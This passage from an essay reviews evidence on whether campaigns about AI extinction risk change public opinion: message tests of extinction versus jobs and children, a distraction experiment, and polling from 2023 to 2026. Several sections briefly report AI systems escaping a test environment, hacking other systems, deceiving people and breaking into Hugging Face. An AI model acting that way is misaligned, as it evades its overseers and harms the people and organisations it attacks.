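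The difference may arise because some messages teach people something, while others only remind them of what they already know. Battiston and colleagues suggest that their own statements worked mostly as reminders, whose effects tend to fade faster. If so, a video about extinction should have its most lasting effect on people who have never heard the argument, like Soares's newcomers. People who have never thought about hog farms also hear little afterwards that might change their minds back. But AI is often in the news, which could either reinforce a video's message or weaken its effect.

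### No test of a whole series

For Humanity and Doom Debates are meant to persuade people over many episodes. There seems to be no published randomised test of any podcast or video series about extinction from AI. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory called for research on podcasts, long-term effects and behaviour.

In one experiment with videos about AI and jobs, described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Each worker saw only a brief demonstration, which is very different from following a weekly show.

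The closest comparison to a series comes from politics. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. They randomly assigned participants to receive recommendations for progressive creators who posted mostly about politics, progressive creators who posted mostly about other topics, or creators who never posted about politics. They also paid a random share of participants to follow the recommendations and quizzed them every two weeks.

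The payments greatly increased how much people watched, according to an abstract published by Rutgers (2026). People paid to follow either kind of progressive creator took more liberal positions on policy around the time of the election. The creators who posted mostly about politics had more influence on people's views of the parties. Even the mostly non-political creators changed people's policy views, which is encouraging for the Frame Fellowship because it recruited creators from other subjects. But people preparing for a quiz watch more closely than someone half listening to a podcast, and general political leanings may be easier to shift than beliefs about one unfamiliar danger.

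Finding out whether each extra episode adds anything would be much harder. Jeong and colleagues tried to measure whether a second article changed people's minds more than the first alone, but their results were too imprecise to tell. They calculated that even a stripped-down experiment would need more than 12,000 people, and a fuller one more than 36,000. These figures assume that the second article has as much effect as the first. If it has less, which they think is likely, the experiment would need even more people.

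But a donor doesn't need that much detail to decide whether to fund a show. They could pay a random half of a group to follow Warning Shots for three months, pay the other half to follow a show about something else, and survey everyone two months after the payments stop. The test would need about 1,600 people in each half to detect a 5-point difference on a question that divides people about evenly, and about 2,300 in each half to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent in the share who write to a lawmaker. At $30 per person, the larger version would cost about $138,000 before allowing for dropouts and staff, less than AI in Context spent on either of its first two documentaries.

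## Message tests: extinction against jobs, children and other harms

Campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that risk. Some want to begin with harms people already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that befriend children, and hope the resulting laws will also guard against catastrophe. Others think only people who understand the extinction risk will ask for measures strong enough to prevent it.

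The fullest case for starting with present harms is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, from November 2025. Two of its four writers, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI policy. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they have no wish to play down the danger. But they have a professional interest in finding that campaigns work when the message is right.

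### Four messages at a time

On 20 and 21 October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online. It had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most compelling and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a test like this is:

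score = share of showings in which people chose the message as most compelling − share in which they chose it as least compelling

A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. Each message appeared about 3,540 times, so chance probably explains little of the difference between the top and bottom themes.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

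Three messages are not many to judge a theme by. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average from zero to below zero. Better extinction messages might also have scored higher, though the writers found that the choice of theme mattered more than how they presented it.

### Appeal, concern or action

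The test was meant to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. But it is described as a choice between more and less compelling messages, which measures appeal. At best, that choice measures people's guesses about what would move them to act, and the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that such guesses are unreliable.

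This kind of test also can't detect a message that strongly moves a few people. Suppose 3 people in 100 would write to a lawmaker after reading about extinction, and the other 97 find the idea silly. Suppose also that everyone finds the jobs message fairly convincing, but only 1 in 100 would write after reading it. The jobs message would win nearly every comparison, but the extinction message would produce three times as many letters. Campaigns depend on minorities of this size, as the Siliconversations video did.

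In the team's own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even if people find jobs the most compelling theme, it may be hard to get them to write letters about it. Children may be a safer theme, since all three messages about them did about equally well and a worried parent can at least demand an age limit.

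In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial closer to what campaigners need. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. The lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who do anything. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, gives the trial's results.

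| Harm | Score on the lab's index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This test is better evidence against leading with extinction than the American one, because people read about the harms at some length and could then sign a petition. But the index only ranks the themes, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that it produced a seventh as many signatures as the environment.

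The trial also weakens the case for leading with jobs. The environment was the best theme in Britain, but it was not among the six that the American team tested. Autonomous weapons may frighten people most. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Social Change Lab found them to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

The founder who wrote the LessWrong post sees the same pattern outside surveys. About 300 people joined PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes much more time than signing a petition, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The march wasn't a pure test of the extinction message either. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops,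 and Transformer's reporter met illustrators angry about copied work and people worried about water. A PauseAI protest eight months earlier had drawn only a few dozen people. The wider coalition may have increased turnout, but so may the additional months of AI news.

### Why extinction might put people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three psychological barriers. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and reminders of death make them defend the beliefs they already hold. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself within months feels unreal. Finally, they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

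All three ideas come from research on other subjects. The writers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI, and existing experiments count against the idea that fear of death makes people shut the message out. Johanna's fearful article raised perceived risk more than her hopeful one. In the writers' own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than messages about inequality and mental health.

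Exponential growth matters most to someone deciding whether to believe in a date such as 2027. A viewer can accept that an AI much better than us at strategy would defeat us, even if they have no view on how soon it will arrive.

The lack of personal experience is the most believable of the three explanations. The writers use it to explain why nuclear war could move people in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* came out. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that gives this explanation some support. All the stories about AI risks raised readers' concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because they were more vivid. Extinction has no victims yet, but fiction can portray some, which is a point in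 favour of AI in Context's stories and films like *Writing Doom*.

### Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians

The advice on whom to approach comes from a separate survey, which the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* presents the survey as proof that AI is about to become a mainstream concern. Participants marked where their views fell between the two statements in each of fifteen opposing pairs. The analysts combined answers that tended to go together into fewer scales, then used a statistical model to sort people into twenty clusters.

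People in five clusters habitually took political action and either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* focuses on two of these clusters.

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Typical members | Highly educated, often in mid-level technical jobs, keen users of AI | Older, more affluent, socially progressive |
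| Main worries | Their own jobs and finances | Society, future generations, AI decisions in war and politics |
| Usual political action | Protests and other civic action | Voting and signing petitions |

Together they make up roughly a tenth of the adults in the five countries. They turned out to be worried and active, which is unsurprising because the analysts chose them partly for those qualities. A campaigner would learn more from knowing which messages move them, but the message test results are broken down by such traits as age, sex, parenthood and vote, not by cluster. The World Guardians might even be a good audience for a message about extinction, since they already worry about climate change and tend to see AI as another danger to the world.

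### From data centres to Hugging Face

Testing single lines can show which subject people prefer, but a video has time to move from one subject to another. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of a longer argument. Engagious, which sells message testing to companies and campaigns, has participants react moment by moment as they listen, then asks them why a passage did or didn't move them. According to its website, it has run these sessions online since 2020, so people from different regions can join the same group.

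The firm held two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends the following order:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Present problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | An OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people |
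| Future problems | People using AI to cause catastrophe or control others, then AI as a threat by itself |
| Government action | Federal testing, compulsory incident reports, a kill switch, tighter chip exports, state laws if Congress does nothing, more local say over data centres |

In July, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face came out, so Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like conjecture in July but now seemed real to them, and Engagious credits the new passage with a sizable persuasive effect.

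The second-round script also acknowledged that the subject sounds like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The claim that AI makes people dumber hadn't persuaded users, because they didn't think it was happening to them, so Engagious replaced it with one about dehumanisation. To measure the effect of the Hugging Face story, the firm would have needed to play both versions to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

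The published summary omits the dial scores, the number of participants and the name of any client. If each of the four groups met once per round with ten members, Engagious heard from about 80 people. That is enough to discover that an argument confuses people or makes them laugh, but far too few to estimate what share of conservatives it would persuade. One confident speaker can also influence everyone else in a group.

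Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script for the opposing side. It found that the script contained many weak arguments, and reports that participants didn't believe the promises about health, food and the economy. This result deserves particular caution, because an AI company with an advertising budget would drop the weak arguments.

Still, moving from a present problem to a future one has some merit, and Sherman had tried it months earlier on For Humanity. Elena Schlossberg came to the subject through data centres, and she found a disastrous mistake more believable than a self-aware machine. Campaigners could test a message about a disastrous mistake against the usual one about systems that escape control.

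### The case for naming extinction

ControlAI tells lawmakers about extinction first because the remedy is so large. In its view, leaders might give up possible economic gains and confront other countries to prevent extinction, but hardly any would do so to protect call-centre jobs.

People who are worried about something else can also be satisfied with something less. Some invented examples show the difficulty:

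| Concern | A law that might satisfy voters | What an AI company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, or a tax on automation | Build superintelligence and pay the tax |
| Children | Age limits on chatbots | Build it and check users' ages |
| Data centres | More local control over planning | Build it in another county |

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans. The hope is that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots will instead lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. The paper's model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda.

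*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Online Safety Act as a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful posts Instagram had shown her. Her case helped to produce the act, which covers far more than his original complaint and which ministers can extend. But the act expanded to cover more harms to users of online services, whereas a chatbot law would have to expand from how companies treat their customers to what they may build in private if it were to address the most serious AI risks. The post describes the overlap between those risks and everyday harms as the least proven part of its argument.

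Results from the Engagious groups support both sides. In the first round, people backed all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners apparently don't need to convince people of extinction risk to win support for testing or kill switches. But none of the six would ban building superintelligence. MIRI and ControlAI want much more than these measures, and there seems to be no published test of which opening message wins the most support for a permanent ban. The nearest evidence is Johanna's experiment, in which the fearful article about catastrophe produced the largest rise in support for a six-month pause.

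Naming extinction is also more candid. A campaigner who privately fears that everyone will die but publicly talks about school homework will have to explain the difference when a journalist discovers the private view. Opponents already accuse the movement of hiding its motives. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement avoided that problem by using the word "extinction" in its single sentence.

PauseAI tries to combine warnings about extinction with concerns about other harms. Its *Communication strategy* tells volunteers to acknowledge deepfakes, job losses and surveillance, and to add that more powerful AI will make them worse, so that these familiar harms become reasons for a pause. Two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, argue that people worried about catastrophe should make building a public movement one of their main tasks, because it may make strong government action more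 likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also favors a public movement but argues that building one narrowly around catastrophe would be difficult and might backfire.

The LessWrong post suggests talking to members of parliament about extinction and to voters about everyday harms. That fits the results of ControlAI's briefings fairly well. But ControlAI also relies on voters to put pressure on MPs, and under this approach an MP it had briefed on superintelligence would get letters from voters about water bills instead.

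ControlAI could test these messages cheaply by showing visitors to its letter-writing page one of four introductions at random: one on extinction, one on jobs, one on children and one following the sequence Engagious recommends. It could then count the letters and read a sample to see what people asked for. The jobs introduction might bring in twice as many letters, for example, but most of them might ask for retraining instead of action on extinction risk.

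### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to extinction messages because they think attention is limited. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

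*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether messages about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. One randomly chosen group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but as little as possible in tone.

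The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction charge predicts that ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, should have fallen:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
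| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance. Only the increase in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

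The fall in the fifth row only just missed that standard, so someone could fairly cite it as evidence of distraction. But the third experiment, which was larger (4,800 people) and had each person rate every statement about present harms instead of just one, found no fall. I therefore think the earlier result was due to chance, though the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones in every group, including the group that had just read about the end of humanity. This fits the American message test, in which messages about jobs and children did best. It also suggests that a channel like Sherman's can alarm viewers about extinction without making them indifferent to harm from the chatbots their children use.

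But participants could say they were very worried about every harm at once, whereas newspapers and regulators have to choose because front-page space and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional attention. A minister who spends a month preparing for a summit on catastrophic risk has a month less for deepfakes, however much voters worry about them. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, which is much less than a regular listener to Warning Shots hears in a month.

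*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the charge that talk of extinction draws institutions' attention away from present harms. Attention to those harms did not fall as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it grew. Britain's 2023 AI summit did emphasise existential risk, but international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, much as climate summits give more time to warming than to local air pollution. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but interest in everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, and attention to bias or deepfakes might have grown faster still without the warnings of extinction.

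Campaigns that lead with jobs could also distract people from extinction risk. Viewers who hear mostly about layoffs and data centres might come to see extinction as the less serious problem, or stop thinking about it. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test that too, by checking whether people who read only about present harms became less worried about catastrophe.

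## Public opinion from 2023 to 2026: campaigns or events

The experiments each tested a few minutes of reading or watching. Opinion polls might show whether several years of podcasts, videos and campaigns have changed what the public thinks, but only where a pollster has asked similar groups of people the same question more than once. Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, describes such polling on AI as rare.

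### Two questions asked repeatedly

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The first result comes from YouGov (2023) and the second from another YouGov (2023) poll that November. MarketingProfs reported the third, and the last two come from YouGov (2025).

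| Date | Sample | Concerned | In the months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's TIME article |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | Statement on extinction, first episodes of For Humanity |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | Launch of Doom Debates |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% | |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | Siliconversations' email video |

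Concern was highest in the first of these polls, before For Humanity, Doom Debates or AI in Context existed. It then fell ten points over the next twenty months, during which the statement on extinction was published and For Humanity and Doom Debates launched. AI in Context can't have caused the later rise, because the June 2025 poll closed nine days before its first video came out.

The rise from 37 to 43 percent may not be real. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll, and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of nearly 6 points, which the rise barely exceeds. The earlier fall from 46 to 36 percent is too big to be explained by chance.

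Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a milder question six times, about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. It most recently asked 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
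| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center (2026) heads its chart of these results "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time," and nearly all of the increase since 2021 came in the eight months after December 2022. ChatGPT became famous in those months, and the TIME article and the statement on extinction appeared. Over the next three years, AI risk channels collected tens of millions of views, and the level of concern hardly changed.

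But Pew's question could miss a change in opinion. Someone who was slightly uneasy about AI in 2023 and terrified by 2026 would give the same answer both times. A person can also fear extinction from AI while enjoying it in daily life.

The share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival also rose by ten points in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). YouGov had been asking the question for six years. The article mentions both ChatGPT and the statement, but the poll can't separate their effects.

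### From 53 percent to 27 to 63

Most other polls on extinction are snapshots with their own wording. Three American ones from the past year asked about nearly the same thing:

| Poll | Sample | Answer counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
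| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |

The first result appears in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the second in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the third in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). If the three results were treated as a trend, belief in extinction would appear to have halved over the winter and then more than doubled in a single summer.

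The answer options explain much of this. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance could honestly choose "moderate" and also say that extinction is unlikely. Without the moderate group, the total falls from 63 percent to 37. That is still ten points above The Argument's figure, a gap that could come from the summer's news, the wording or the restriction to registered voters.

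People also agree with statements that don't fit together. In the Yahoo poll, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, but 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central reported. At least 24 percent must have said both. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of YouGov's early results, warned that people will always answer polls about ideas they know nothing about, but that their answers are easily changed and don't affect how they vote.

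Questions about policy have the same problem. In September 2026 Politico's pollster asked people in six countries, including Britain, whether to pause or continue work on more powerful AI. Between 45 and 51 percent in each country chose a pause, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The same month, Opinium found that 37 percent of British adults favoured a pause until there are stronger safeguards and another 18 percent favoured stopping altogether, a total of 55 percent. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, which published the Opinium results, also reports that 69 percent wanted more regulation and 6 percent less.

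None of the polls here has a campaign group as its named sponsor, but a campaigner could still pick the wording that gives the highest number, and a company could pick the wording that gives the lowest.

### Believing it and ranking it

People can agree with a statement without caring much about it, so pollsters also measure salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. The strictest test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without showing them a list. Gallup does this every month. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports that 1 percent of Americans named advances in computers or technology in April 2026, and fewer did in every other month from January to July. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted a few people worried about AI under unemployment or "other".

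Surveys that list the issues produce higher figures. When The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, 6 percent included AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked about 16 issues one by one, and 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. The economy got 84 percent, and AI came eleventh, just below gun policy. The share of voters who call AI important ranges from almost none to 44 percent, depending on how much the question makes people choose between issues.

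In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 7 percent of those who thought extinction was likely (2 in 27) ranked AI in their top two, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Thinking that AI is likely to kill everyone apparently makes hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

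This should worry MIRI and ControlAI, whose plans depend on voters putting pressure on politicians. A video could convince millions of people that extinction is likely without giving politicians a reason to act. But Jain's headline that these voters don't care is too strong, since people can care about an issue that is only their third or fourth priority.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think a crisis would change the ranking. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

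Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, before most details of the attack on Hugging Face were public. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans from 28 September to 4 October, after the attack and the September warnings, for *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but 74 percent were very concerned about gas and energy prices, up from 43 percent in January. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) came out the same month. AI may well have become more important to voters over the summer, but they also had other major concerns, especially prices.

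### Too many causes in one summer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was also in the news that summer. Coxon gave his warning as he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Politico's pollster began interviewing the next day.

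We can infer little from a high number in that poll about which of these events mattered, or whether any did, because there is no earlier result for the same question. Even if there were, a rise could be due to anything that happened between the two polls. Sanders had proposed his ban that month, and AI in Context, Doom Debates and Warning Shots were publishing throughout.

Some worries had been growing for longer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, months before the attack. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Data centres also cause anger. In Pew's October survey, 61 percent of voters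 disliked leaders who support building them nearby, and 8 percent liked them.

The best evidence of a recent change in fear of extinction comes from YouGov again. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around early September 2026, concern developed very differently on the two sides of politics:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 61% |
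| Conservatives concerned | 45% | 44% |

An alarming event that everyone heard about should have frightened some conservatives too. Perhaps it did, but loyalty to a president who wants America to win the AI race cancelled the effect. Liberals may also have become warier of anything that Trump and the technology companies support. Someone in the forum discussion of YouGov's early results guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in late September that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

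The campaigns don't easily explain this pattern either. A video that persuades people by explaining an argument should persuade conservatives as well as liberals, unless only liberals watch it. If party loyalty caused most of the change, opinion could shift back when the parties change their positions.

Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Priya Minhas of Opinium attributed this to recent warnings from people inside the industry. But the question itself gave the warnings as a reason, and people who had simply lost interest in chatbots might have agreed with it. Records of how much the same people used AI before and after September would be better evidence.

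Credit is also hard to divide when a campaign and an event reinforce each other. In an invented example, a campaign alone would raise concern by 1 point and an attack alone by 4, but the two together would raise it by 8 because the campaign had already explained why such an attack was dangerous. The campaign added 1 point if we count it first and 4 if we count it last. Engagious may have seen something similar when it added the attack on Hugging Face to its script.

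### Was the audience big enough?

The direct effect of the channels on a national poll depends on how many people they reached:

change in the national figure = share of adults reached × change among those reached

AI in Context's first two documentaries, Spartz's most popular video, the Frame fellows' work and ControlAI's two largest collaborations have about 33 million views worldwide in total. Under the generous assumption that half of those views came from American adults and each was from a different person, the videos would have reached almost 17 million people, or about 6 percent of America's roughly 270 million adults.

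If one in ten of those viewers became concerned about extinction and stayed concerned, the national figure would rise by 0.6 points. A poll of 1,100 people is far too small to detect that change. Detecting it would take two polls with more than 50,000 participants each. To raise the national figure by six points directly, the videos would have had to persuade nearly every American who watched.

The sum leaves out the podcasts and many smaller videos, but their audiences overlap heavily with the audiences it includes. Doubling the reach would raise the effect to only 1.2 percentage points. The channels could still have changed many minds, since 0.6 percent of American adults is about 1.6 million people. They could also have had a much larger effect on a small group, such as computer science students, that would not show up in a national poll.

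### What staggered exposure would show

A campaign could measure its effect by reaching some places before others. The AI Risk Network already buys advertising on Google, which lets advertisers choose where their adverts appear. It could pick half of a list of American cities at random, advertise there for three months, and then move to the rest. Pollsters would survey people in all the cities before the campaign, after the first three months and at the end.

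In a hypothetical result, concern rises over the first three months from 40 to 52 percent in the cities that get the adverts first, and from 40 to 50 percent in the others. Everyone saw the same national news, so the ten-point rise in both groups is attributed to events, party politics and other outside causes, and the extra two points to the campaign. The evidence that the campaign had an effect is stronger if the second group catches up when its adverts start.

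Such a test would need a lot of advertising in each place. Showing adverts ten times to each of a million people would cost $300,000 at the three cents a view that Abramovitch quoted. The test would also need dozens of cities, because a factory closure or a fight over a data centre can change opinion in a single city. It would miss any effect that spreads through national news, which reaches both groups.

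Politico's poll of six countries happens to allow a crude comparison between English-speaking countries and others. Four-fifths of Doom Debates' audience lives in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the other large channels also publish in English. If these channels had driven support for a pause, it should be clearly higher in those three countries than in France, Germany and Spain, but it varies by only about six points across all six. The share who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity was higher in the United States, at 17 percent, than the six-country average of 12 percent. Neither result settles much, because the countries differ in many other ways and there is no earlier poll to show where each one started.

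### Through journalists and politicians

The size of a video's direct audience may be a poor measure of its influence, because reaching one television producer or one senator could affect more people than a million ordinary views. Hubinger's warning spread this way, through CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios, according to SmarterArticles.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is the clearest example of a campaign reaching the public through the news, since newspapers around the world reported it. It was both a campaign and an event, and it came out during the eight months when Pew recorded its only large jump. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, and YouGov's American figure was 46 percent before the statement and 43 percent six months after it.

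The evidence that campaigns influenced politicians is ControlAI's role in the British and American bills on superintelligence. The bills put the subject back in the news, but that doesn't show that the coverage changed public opinion. Polls can then influence politics in turn. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), for example, reported Politico's result alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there are rules.

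There is less evidence about journalists. The channels can list the reporters who have interviewed them, but a reporter who covers AI would probably have written about Coxon's resignation anyway. Researchers could ask the reporters who covered it where they first heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and check their answers against their earlier articles. If many named a podcast or video, view counts would greatly understate the channels' influence.
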